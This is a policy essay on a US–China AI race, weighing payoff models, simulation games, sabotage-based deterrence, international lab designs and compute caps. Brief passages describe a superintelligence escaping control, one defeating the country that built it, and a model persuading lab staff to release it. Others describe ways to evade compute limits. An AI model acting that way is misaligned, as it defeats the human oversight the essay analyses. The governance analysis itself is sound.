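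More recent testimony supports this view. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". Chan (2026) described a broad effort across chips, data centres, models and applications, in which AI is a tool for other national goals. The Commission's own researchers now describe something similar in *Two Loops* (2026), which argues that factories using AI generate industrial data, and that open models let China do this with less computing power. China might therefore gain an advantage in its physical economy despite limits on training chips. That is a serious competitive worry, but it doesn't depend on China building superintelligence.

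The House committees are much more suspicious of Chinese intentions, but even they mostly describe a contest other than a race to AGI. They conclude that Beijing uses state policy and capital to spread open-weight models so that other countries become dependent on them, much as Huawei's cheap equipment spread through American telephone networks. They also find that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, China is for now largely a follower, as Kokotajlo argues.

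Open weights are some evidence against a secret race. A state that expected to win by having the most capable model would not let its companies give rivals a copy. But a country that is behind may publish its models to win users and then stop once it catches up, and Beijing could be holding better systems back. The committees also include an annex on the developer Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. Military interest in AI doesn't amount to a race for superintelligence, although it would make one easier to start.

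Chinese diplomacy is harder to interpret. In November 2024 Xi Jinping reportedly called for more dialogue and cooperation on AI when he met President Biden in Lima, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation. These offers could be sincere, but a country that is behind would also be expected to make them, since it loses less from shared limits than the leader does and gains a say in the rules. American officials would learn more by responding with specific limits and inspections than by arguing about China's motives.

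Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of a Chinese race almost entirely to "US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that benefit from the story. Helberg was advising the chief executive of Palantir, a defence software company, when he made his claim, which is a reason to check it carefully but not to dismiss it.

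I would not put much weight on public statements in either direction, however.

Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have long named AGI as their goal. The state could adopt that goal without announcing it. It would be stronger evidence of a state program if companies suddenly ended open releases, several of them pooled their chips, or leading researchers stopped publishing. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may start to race because it believes the United States already has.

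### Which parts of a crash program exist?

| Element | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Over $5 billion for AI in science; private investors pay for frontier models | State capital supports AI developers; no known AGI budget |
| Priority | Faster permits for data centres | Strong support for AI in industry; no known priority for AGI |
| Security | Hardened systems and a planned incident-reporting system; labs remain private | Companies publish many of their models' weights |
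| Merged labs | None | None known |
| Stated aim | To win a race for "Super Intelligence", now the official term for all AI | To lead the world in AI by 2030 |

Private companies in the United States have the money, chips and researchers that a crash AGI program would need, so government spending alone understates the country's capacity. The Defense Production Act might let a president redirect some of them. But the government does not pool the companies' resources or direct them toward AGI. Doing so would be the hardest part politically, because it would mean choosing among competing companies.

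China may find pooling easier because its government has more power over private companies, but it has fewer advanced chips to pool and is not publicly known to have decided to try. An American president who launched a crash program to catch up with a Chinese one would be responding to a program that nobody has shown to exist. The next scheduled occasion for a change in American policy is around February 12, 2027, when the Super Intelligence Force's 120 days run out.

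## Does the case for racing hold on its own assumptions?

The case for racing holds only partly on its own assumptions. If the first country to build superintelligence could defeat everyone else, its rivals would have good reason to attack the project or steal from it before it finished. Progress fast enough to create such a lead would also leave little time to make the AI safe. These dangers make a race very risky, but they don't show that a country should hold back alone. On the same assumptions, it could end up at the mercy of a rival that kept going. Whether restraint makes sense depends on how likely the other side is to restrain itself and how bad it would be to guess wrong.

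### The argument for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the fullest case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects China to start racing once its leaders see what AI can do, and he wants the United States to be well ahead by then. He does not claim that China was already racing in 2024.

Aschenbrenner's argument begins with a decisive military advantage, meaning a lead large enough to defeat any rival and prevent nuclear retaliation. Superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, which could do a century of military research in less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31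 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast.

He thinks nuclear weapons would not protect the country that loses the race. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

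Aschenbrenner also thinks China could compete by building faster than the United States and stealing American technology. He estimated in 2024 that Chinese AI chips cost two to three times as much for the same performance, which a determined government could afford. Over the previous decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. American labs were ahead in algorithms, but he considered their security so poor that China could steal them.

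He calls the hope for a safety treaty fanciful, because any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that it might never catch up if it fell a few months behind. He contrasts this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of weapons, so secretly building more would have gained it little. He thinks that a world with no nuclear weapons would be much less stable, because the first country to cheat could threaten everyone else, and that limits on AI would fail for the same reason.

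The last part of the argument is about safety. With a two-year lead, the United States could pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move much of its compute to alignment research, and still finish first. With a two-month lead it could do neither. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs, in return for accepting rules on safety and proliferation.

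A lead does allow a developer to be more cautious, but it improves safety only if the developer gives up some of it by slowing down. A government that believes a few months could decide everything will find that hard to do.

### What rivals would do about it

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the premises of the case for racing for the sake of argument and examines what else follows from them. It assumes that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. The paper points out that this advantage has to arrive suddenly. If progress were gradual, rivals could keep up with their own projects, or would see early that they were losing and intervene.

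A country that expected its rival to acquire such a weapon would regard the project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres or chip factories before the work was finished. This could start a nuclear war, but the attacker might choose a cyberattack or a conventional strike and bet that the fighting would stay limited. American advocates have given China reason to worry. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Aschenbrenner himself writes that the incentives for first strikes will be "tremendous", at least initially, and explains in a footnote that each side would have a limited time to disable the other's computers before one of them pulled ahead for good.

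A rival could also steal the work instead of attacking it. If Chinese spies can get into the American project, China keeps pace and the United States gains no lead from its spending. If security keeps them out, China can no longer catch up by stealing and has a stronger reason to attack. Tight security would probably also concentrate the work at fewer sites, which are easier to hit. Aschenbrenner's most urgent demand is to lock down the labs, which by this reasoning would reduce the risk of theft but make war more likely.

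Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might leave a US project alone, none of which does much to support racing. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing either. The United States might hide its project, but China would probably notice the enormous data centres and power supplies. Or China might expect to win, but that would require a very close race, which would leave no time for safety.

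The deal Aschenbrenner would offer from a position of strength has a similar problem. He wants to offer it when rivals know they will lose, partly to prevent last-ditch sabotage, but that is also when they would be most tempted to attempt it. To accept, they would have to believe that a country able to destroy their armed forces would keep its promise to leave them alone indefinitely.

Rapid improvement would also make a superintelligence harder to control. To give its owner a decisive advantage, a superintelligence would have to beat existing armies and any AI that rivals built slightly later. Katzke and Futerman infer that it would probably have to improve extremely fast. Control methods that worked on weaker systems would then be more likely to fail, and researchers would have very little time to replace them. A runaway AI that could defeat the great powers could presumably defeat the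 country that built it. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely a loss of control is, but they argue that it is both more likely and more damaging if the racers' own assumption is true. They add that even an obedient superintelligence would give the few people who commanded it enormous power over their own country.

The critique applies only to people who accept the premises of the case for racing. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, can want the United States to stay ahead in chips and software without facing these objections. Katzke and Futerman treat that as a separate, more common policy that does not require a race to superintelligence.

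### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

A government may have reason to build superintelligence even if it thinks doing so is dangerous. Katzke and Futerman imagine a United States that is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. A government that cares only about its own survival will build, because 10% is less than 20%.

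An agreement would change the answer if it brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. The example also shows how far national and human interests can diverge. If China, too, had a 10% chance of losing control, American restraint would cut the risk to human survival from 10% to 2%, yet the government in the example would still build. Katzke and Futerman recall the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the first atomic test destroying the atmosphere. Their own case for restraint relies on each government preferring, for its own sake, that nobody builds, so it doesn't require governments to be that unselfish.

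They call this situation a trust dilemma. Both sides prefer joint restraint to any other outcome, but each would rather race than hold back if the other races. They illustrate this with the payoffs below, where higher numbers are better and the American payoff is listed first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

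(The table in their paper, read the same way, swaps the 0 and the 2. Restraint would then be the best choice whatever the other side did, which contradicts their text.)

Let p be the chance that China holds back. The United States can then expect:

- from holding back: 10p + 0(1 − p) = 10p
- from racing: 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p

Holding back is better when 10p is greater than 1 + p, or when p is above 1/9 (about 11%). On these numbers, the United States should hold back even if it thinks China will probably race. Verification, by which states check that others keep an agreement, only has to raise p above this threshold, which is why Katzke and Futerman say it could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

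The threshold is so low because the payoff for holding back alone is 0, only slightly worse than the 1 for a joint race. That doesn't fit the rest of the argument, in which a state regards being at a rival's mercy as the worst outcome. If the payoff for holding back alone is −100, holding back yields 10p − 100(1 − p), which beats the 1 + p from racing only when p is above 101/109, or about 93%. A government with those payoffs would need to be nearly certain that the other side would hold back too.

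More generally, the threshold depends on how much worse it is to hold back alone than to join a race (L, for loss) and how much better joint restraint is than racing alone (G, for gain). Restraint is the better choice when p is greater than L / (L + G). The table shows how much the threshold changes with L and G. The first row uses Katzke and Futerman's numbers, and the others are only illustrations.

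| What the government believes | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Chance of restraint needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every outcome but joint restraint is about equally poor | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |
| Holding back alone is a disaster | 10 | 2 | 1 | −100 | 93% |
| A joint race is almost as disastrous | 10 | 2 | −90 | −100 | 56% |
| Racing alone is very dangerous too | 10 | −50 | −90 | −100 | 14% |
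| Winning the race is best of all | 10 | 12 | 1 | 0 | No chance is high enough |

Katzke and Futerman's conclusion is more plausible with the payoffs in the fourth row than with their own. They expect war or a runaway AI if countries race each other, and they think even a country racing alone might lose control of its AI. A government that agreed with them would have little to lose by trying restraint, because racing would probably ruin it anyway.

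The last row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whether the other holds back (12 against 10) or races (1 against 0), so both race and get 1 each instead of 10. Aschenbrenner seems to see the situation roughly this way, since he thinks a country with a long lead could build superintelligence safely and then set the rules. An agreement could still work, but inspectors would have to detect cheating early enough for the other side to catch up.

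The disagreement is mostly about whether the winner of a race would keep control of what it built. The two governments could also disagree about this. If Washington thought it could win safely, it would race, and Beijing would then have to race even if it saw only a trust dilemma.

### What happened in simulated races

Katzke and Futerman support their warning about attacks with a role-playing game, *Intelligence Rising*. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 sessions of the game, almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024.

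The players usually form four teams, one each for the American and Chinese governments and two for technology companies. A turn covers about two years. In each turn, every team chooses two policies, such as a hacking operation or a recruitment drive, and divides its research effort among AI projects. Teams can keep these choices secret. A facilitator then works out what happens, partly by rolling dice. Near the end, teams may be able to build an AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and another dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

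In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked to stop the leader from finishing, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan, mainly because of the island's chip factories. Hacking often mattered more than armies, because a team with strong cyber forces could steal a better AI than it had built. Thefts in the final turn often disrupted everyone's plans.

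The games also tested whether a leader would use its lead for safety. No team delayed its most advanced AI because of safety worries, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many of these players knew about the dangers of AI, and some had spent the game lecturing others about them. This counts against Aschenbrenner's plan, which relies on the leader slowing down at the critical moment.

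The results give Katzke and Futerman little more support. Players agreed to slow down or to develop the AI jointly in only a few games, and defections were common in those games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the best outcomes came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over years and agreed on strict verification.

These results are weak evidence about real governments. The three facilitators helped design the game, ruled on the players' open-ended moves and co-wrote the article from their recollections. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and they reported many findings with phrases like "quite a few" instead of counts. Most players came from Europe or the United States, so Westerners often had to guess how Chinese leaders would behave. The game also favours conflict. Teams have their own victory conditions, and after they sign a treaty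 the facilitator privately asks each party whether it wants to cheat. Players who say yes face no real-world consequences. The games are therefore more useful for finding ways a race could go wrong than for estimating how often it would.

The facilitators argue that rivals should guarantee each other's independence before anyone builds such an AI, and they say they have grown more accepting of a Chinese victory if Western states keep their autonomy. A believable guarantee would make holding back alone less disastrous, so restraint would require less trust. But the facilitators don't know what would stop the winner from breaking its promise, and they think a solution would need unprecedented cooperation on the most sensitive technology either state has.

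### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in early 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of attack to create stability. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start by secretly degrading a training run, and in the extreme case they could bomb the data centres. Every leading state knows this, so none should make such a bid. The three believe AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that the great powers are already in this position.

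The proposal is also an argument against an American Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend it in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance. If they are right, a crash program that announced this goal would provoke rivals to sabotage it and stop it. A race would also distort officials' judgement. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

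The threat of sabotage is much less certain to work. A state will only run the risk of carrying out sabotage if it expects something terrible otherwise. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the premises behind the idea, therefore starts with the question of whether China expects an American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or China would no longer be a great power. Chinese leaders who expected a smaller loss might accept it.

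Rendall and colleagues doubt that politicians would act in time, because politicians are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. It is also unclear whether cyberattacks could do enough damage. Bombing would be more reliable, but they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They allow that this could change if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, since the United States was willing to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

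Sabotage is also hard to time. If a lead of a few months is decisive, a saboteur who waits for proof may be too late, but one who acts early is attacking what looks like an ordinary AI company. One attack also might not be enough. In the simulation games, disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it and made the players more suspicious of each other.

Secrecy causes another problem, which the political scientist Karl Mueller discusses in a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Unlike a large missile strike, a cyberattack or an assassination might remain covert, and a state cannot credibly threaten to punish an attacker it can't identify. A rival is therefore most likely to try covert sabotage. But covert sabotage is poor at deterring anyone, since engineers who blame a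 failed training run on a software bug will start it again.

MAIM would in effect create a capability ceiling that nobody had agreed on. Each country would have to guess how far it could go before the other attacked, and a wrong guess could start a war. If sabotage is a real possibility, both countries would have good reason to agree on a written limit.

### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

Most of these arguments are weaker if superintelligence cannot disarm a nuclear power. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks it probably can't. A defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its control systems from outside networks and prepare other ways to deliver a bomb. The attacker would have to defeat all these measures at once without having tested the operation under real conditions.

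The attack would also need to be almost perfect. If the attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 nuclear weapons, at least one weapon would still survive about 63% of the time. Fearon concludes that even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more that AI will help small groups to make weapons of mass destruction and to undermine societies from within.

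Aschenbrenner would reply that superintelligence could find methods nobody has thought of, such as a way to deactivate nuclear weapons remotely. Rendall and colleagues have some sympathy with this. They compare people who speculate about such things to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them, and they criticise Fearon for treating superintelligence as less of a threat because it is hard to conceive of. Viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine. This is a fair objection to confidence in nuclear deterrence, but it also applies to the racers' confidence in a decisive military advantage. If nobody can say how superintelligence would defeat a nuclear power, such an advantage is a possibility to guard against but a poor basis for national strategy.

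If Fearon is right, a country could survive coming second. The United States could then afford to go more slowly, and China would have less reason to attack an American project. But leaders would have to believe him. Mueller stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers think AI can do, even if they are wrong. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear weapons.

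Rendall and colleagues describe other routes to war that don't require a disarming weapon. Governments can count missiles but not AI capabilities, so both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win. One of them might not know that the other had already hacked its systems. A race could also encourage governments to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. A state that was falling behind might find this attractive, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions.

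Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that a faster race could be safer. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when states are unsure what their rivals have, which makes miscalculation more likely. A quick and transparent race would shorten that period, but a state trying to protect its lead has a strong incentive to hide what it can do. Brundage considers speed itself a danger, since competitors cut corners on safety and security to go faster.

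Fearon's argument gives no reason to think the risk of losing control of the AI is lower, and Rendall and colleagues consider this the worst of three risks in a race. The others are that the United States loses and that the race starts a war. If several states are racing, the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. But no state gains when a rival loses control, so Rendall and colleagues suggest that governments share solutions to the alignment problem even without a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would make a race less deadly. By the arithmetic above, it would also make racing more attractive, so governments would need more trust in each other before they chose to stop.

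## How would a single international lab hold a ceiling?

For a single international lab to hold a ceiling, member states would have to stop everyone else from training AI above an agreed level, and the lab would have to keep itself from building stronger systems until it knew they were safe. Existing proposals explain fairly well how states could limit everyone else, but they give much less detail on who would restrain the lab.

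### The MAGIC design

The simplest proposal for a single international lab is the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). Hausenloy and colleagues want to stop dangerous systems before anyone trains them, because an AI's abilities can grow quickly during training and a later inspection may come too late. Most AI developers rent computing power from cloud companies. Member states would require these companies to refuse any training run above a set size. The companies already track how much computing their customers use, so the ban could start without a new monitoring system.

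A rule for cloud companies would miss developers that own their chips, so members would also keep a directory of advanced chips. They would refuse to sell chips, chip designs or chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out of the treaty or broke it.

The lab's researchers would start at the level of the best existing models, which in 2023 meant GPT-4, and look for designs that people can understand and keep within known bounds. If they couldn't prove that a model was safe, they would wait for a breakthrough before building anything more capable.

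The lab would keep its computers off the internet and divide its work so that few people saw all of it. Staff would accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and could go to prison for leaking secrets. After leaving, they could not do similar work elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that a large organisation can keep secrets, although Soviet spies infiltrated it.

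Recruiters would have to weigh expertise and security against fair representation of the member states. Under the proposed compromise, as many countries as possible would join the ban, but only a small group would work on the most advanced research. A country could therefore give up its own frontier AI and still have no citizens working on that research. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that one lab might produce fewer ideas than many. They would consider a network of fewer than ten labs, each with its own scientific direction, although that would mean more sites to guard.

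In return, members would share the benefits. The lab would begin with narrow scientific tools, similar to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and give the results to every member after checking that they were safe. If it later built safe general-purpose systems, members would also share the profits. This is a good offer for a country that has no chance of leading in AI, but a weaker one for the United States or China, which would be giving up the chance to lead. Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside but suggest that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national bans and build the treaty from those.

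### The lab as part of a treaty

Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC proposal, has since helped fit the lab into larger plans. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) combines it with a global cap on training compute and a rule that developers must show a risky experiment is acceptably safe before running it. *A Narrow Path*, published in 2024 by Miotti's campaign group ControlAI, goes further and has three phases. In the first, countries pass laws and set up regulators that should prevent superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, they build international institutions that keep those measures from collapsing under rivalry. In the third, scientists learn to measure intelligence properly and to build powerful AI that people can control.

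Miotti said in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* that the 20-year figure partly reflects how slowly governments work. He said it also forces planners to ask whether their measures would last that long.

The plan's joint lab is called GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development. It would do more advanced research than private companies could, under the security that governments use for military secrets, and share what it had proved safe. A separate International AI Safety Commission, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites, would monitor compute and check that each country licensed its developers. Separating the two bodies is sensible because an inspectorate that also ran the lab would have a stake in the lab's experiments.

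The plan would also limit the total computing power of each data centre, in addition to the size of each training run. The aim is to give inspectors a long "breakout time", a term from nuclear arms control for how long a cheat would need to build the forbidden thing. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief on licensing within a single country, has numbers that show how this could work. Developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, and data centres would need one if they could perform more than 10^17 FLOP per second. The fastest data centre that could operate without a licence would reach the training limit in:

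10^25 FLOP ÷ 10^17 FLOP per second = 10^8 seconds, or about three years

At 40% of theoretical speed, which Berg and Ho assumed for a large training run, the data centre would take about eight years to train the model. Inspectors would have plenty of time to notice. But if training methods became three times as efficient each year, after two years the same data centre could train an equally capable model in under eleven months.

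The brief does not include an international lab, so a country could adopt its licensing system without waiting for a treaty.

### A high-containment lab instead of a national project

In *A Joint International AI Lab*, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) compare an international lab with an "AGI Manhattan Project" run by one country. Their paper, for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, considers what countries should build if they are already willing to cooperate on this scale. It covers the lab's functions and governance, how the lab would keep its research from leaking, and how it would identify and respond to AI developments that threatened the world.

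This last function distinguishes an international lab from a national project. Researchers at the frontier are well placed to recognise a dangerous system. An international lab could warn every member about it, whereas a national project in a race would have good reason to keep the discovery secret.

Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy model the lab's operating rules and decisions on Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, the most secure biological laboratories, where scientists study viruses such as Ebola. The comparison is useful because the precautions depend on the virus being studied and apply however responsible the scientists are. But virologists usually know which virus they are handling, whereas AI researchers may not know what a new model can do until after they have trained it. An AI model might also persuade staff to let it out, which a virus can't do.

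### One ceiling for the lab and another for everyone else

I will call the limit on everyone outside the lab the outer ceiling, and the limit on the lab itself the inner ceiling. States could enforce the outer ceiling perfectly while their shared lab went straight to building superintelligence. This is easy to miss when a treaty bans all other advanced AI.

Some proposed joint projects would not cap their own capabilities. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the two countries together back the best AI lab in the world. This would give them less reason to race each other, but a lab that has to be the best is under pressure to keep building more capable systems. MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" would likewise share control of a project that eventually builds superintelligence.

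The distinction is clearest in an earlier paper from the same Canadian think tank, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues would allow AI that poses very high risks only inside a joint lab, and would ban AI that poses extreme risks even there until it could be made safe. Similarly, *A Narrow Path* would let GUARD go further than private companies but not build superintelligence. MAGIC's inner ceiling starts at the level of existing models and rises as the lab proves its work safe.

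Any design that lets the lab exceed the outer ceiling faces an objection wherever that ceiling is set. If the ceiling is low enough to be clearly safe, some useful systems just above it will also be safe, and states will want them for their own armies and hospitals. If it is so high that exceeding it could be catastrophic, the lab shouldn't exceed it either, because an AI that escapes human control is just as dangerous if an international organisation built it. It is also easier to persuade a country to accept a ceiling that applies to everyone than one that exempts the lab.

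I think the objection is partly right. It assumes that a system is either safe or unsafe, when in practice there will be a range of risks. Suppose, for illustration, that each project that trains a model above the outer ceiling has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. With 20 independent projects, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. A range of capabilities could therefore be tolerable for one careful lab but not for 20 competing ones. The inner ceiling has to mark the top of that range, and nobody knows where that is.

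This reply doesn't answer the objection that even one attempt would probably go wrong. For that reason, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* limits training and research without exempting any lab. Plan A also doesn't rely on a single lab, and keeps several developers under joint limits.

A mistake by the lab would also make the outer ceiling much harder to enforce. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but someone else can then run it on a few. Until a dangerous model exists, inspectors can concentrate on large clusters. Once the lab has trained one, they also have to worry about every small cluster that could run a stolen copy.

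If the lab trained a model above the ceiling by mistake, it could not reliably undo this by deleting the model. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training also leaves copies on many chips, along with versions saved during the run. Barnett says nobody has found a way to prove to another state that every copy is gone. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt, but this point doesn't depend on his wider views. The members of a joint lab would also suspect each other of keeping copies.

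### Who could raise the lab's limit?

Hausenloy and colleagues would let MAGIC raise its inner ceiling only once the lab's current models are "provably safe", but they name no committee or vote that would decide when the lab had met this standard. Nobody can yet prove that a general-purpose model is safe, and Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence so far for the safer designs they hope to find. If members took "provably" literally, the lab might never get past its first stage. If they accepted strong evidence instead, they would have to decide how strong it must be, while some of them were impatient for the benefits.

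Other proposals specify parts of the procedure. Miotti and Wasil would require the lab to show before each critical experiment that the risk was acceptable, so a lack of evidence would count against going ahead. In *Keep the Future Human*, an agency lowers the compute caps as algorithms improve and can raise them only for developers that offer provable guarantees of safety. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would allow development above a compute threshold but subject it to audits, and the auditors could pause it if they found the risks unacceptable. ControlAI's brief would give a national AI Safety Board the power to set thresholds and shut models down, with advice from a group of scientists.

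These ideas still leave open how rival states would vote. A sensible rule would make it much harder to raise the inner ceiling than to lower it. For example, an increase might require approval from both the United States and China and from three-quarters of an independent expert board, while a much smaller group could order a pause. Neither country should be able to veto a pause, because a country with a veto could keep a dangerous experiment going to protect its own interests.

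Such a rule can lead to deadlock. A country that thought its rival was blocking progress for selfish reasons might leave the treaty, and its scientists would take home much of what they had learned. Members could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance to raise the limit slightly each day unless the board found a reason to stop. This would also avoid a sudden jump in capabilities at the end of a long pause. But the limit would then rise by default, even if safety research had made no progress, which reverses Miotti and Wasil's burden of proof.

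The board would also have to vote on each increase before the new system was trained, and Barnett stresses that nobody knows exactly what an AI system will be able to do before then. The best available evidence would come from slightly weaker models, so the increase should be small enough for that evidence to remain relevant.

### A ceiling on training compute

Training compute is the easiest thing to measure. It requires physical chips and a lot of electricity, and inspectors can check both before a forbidden model exists. But compute is only a proxy for capability, and supporters of strict limits have suggested very different caps. *Keep the Future Human* gives 10^27 FLOP as an example, a thousand times MAGIC's 10^24.

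A fixed cap also loosens as training methods improve. If they become r times as efficient each year, then after t years a cap of C allows a model that would originally have needed:

C × r^t

If efficiency triples each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow the equivalent of 243 × 10^24 FLOP after five years (3^5 = 243). That is about 12 times the compute used for GPT-4, on Berg and Ho's figures.

To keep capability where it was, the members would have to divide the cap by 243 over five years, to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. A developer would need around 290 H100 chips to reach the original cap in 100 days, but a single H100 could reach the lowered cap in about four months. Inspectors who had begun by watching large clusters would therefore have to track individual chips.

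The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study that, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found an improvement of 2.83 times a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the rounded figure to illustrate the problem inspectors would face. In its example, if a model took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022, an equally capable one would take only about 1,000 in 2024.

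More recent estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly two to six times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, has a best guess of about ten times, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest figure, based on how quickly the compute needed to match a given capability falls. That rate is close to the one that matters for a treaty, since a cheat would often be trying to match a capability that others had already reached.

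| Efficiency gain each year | What a fixed cap allows after two years | What it allows after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times as much | 32 times as much |
| 3 times | 9 times as much | 243 times as much |
| 10 times | 100 times as much | 100,000 times as much |
| 60 times | 3,600 times as much | About 780 million times as much |

I would not take the bottom right of this table literally, because the estimates rely on small datasets and developers often don't publish how much compute they used. Epoch AI also reports a criticism that one of its earlier estimates may have been up to nine times too high.

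A compute cap might also slow the algorithmic progress that undermines it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that many efficiency gains appear only when developers use more compute. In its experiments, the Transformer, the design used in modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM in training runs of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If developers could no longer scale up, they would gain less from ideas like this. But the experiments were much smaller than modern training runs, and applying their results to a run of 10^23 FLOP means extrapolating about 100,000-fold.

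Evidence also suggests that progress would continue under a cap. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. Developers can also reduce compute through distillation, in which they train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and needed only 3% as much compute. Distillation is a particular problem for a joint lab because, if it let the public use its best models, outsiders could train on the answers and get similar abilities while staying under the cap.

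The lab's safety research could leak in the same way. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that a method for getting the same abilities from a smaller, more understandable model might also make the largest models much more powerful. So they would have the lab check its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states.

Developers could also evade a compute cap without improving their algorithms much. They might split one training run among many small data centres, each of which looks harmless. They might also train a permitted model and then let it reason for much longer on each problem, which can make it more capable without further training. Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters to make splitting a run harder. He also thinks that a pause of more than a few months would need limits on research into more efficient AI. Inspectors could regularly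 interview researchers about their work. Few people can advance the frontier, so a government would find it hard to recruit them for a secret program without anyone noticing. These checks would stop working if AI systems could do the research instead.

### Tests and banned capabilities

Members could instead limit what a model can do, however much compute went into it. Miotti suggested comparing AI systems with remote workers. A model that outperformed them would count as having crossed the compute threshold, even if its developers had used very little compute. Everyone could understand this test, and it would catch a sudden improvement in algorithms.

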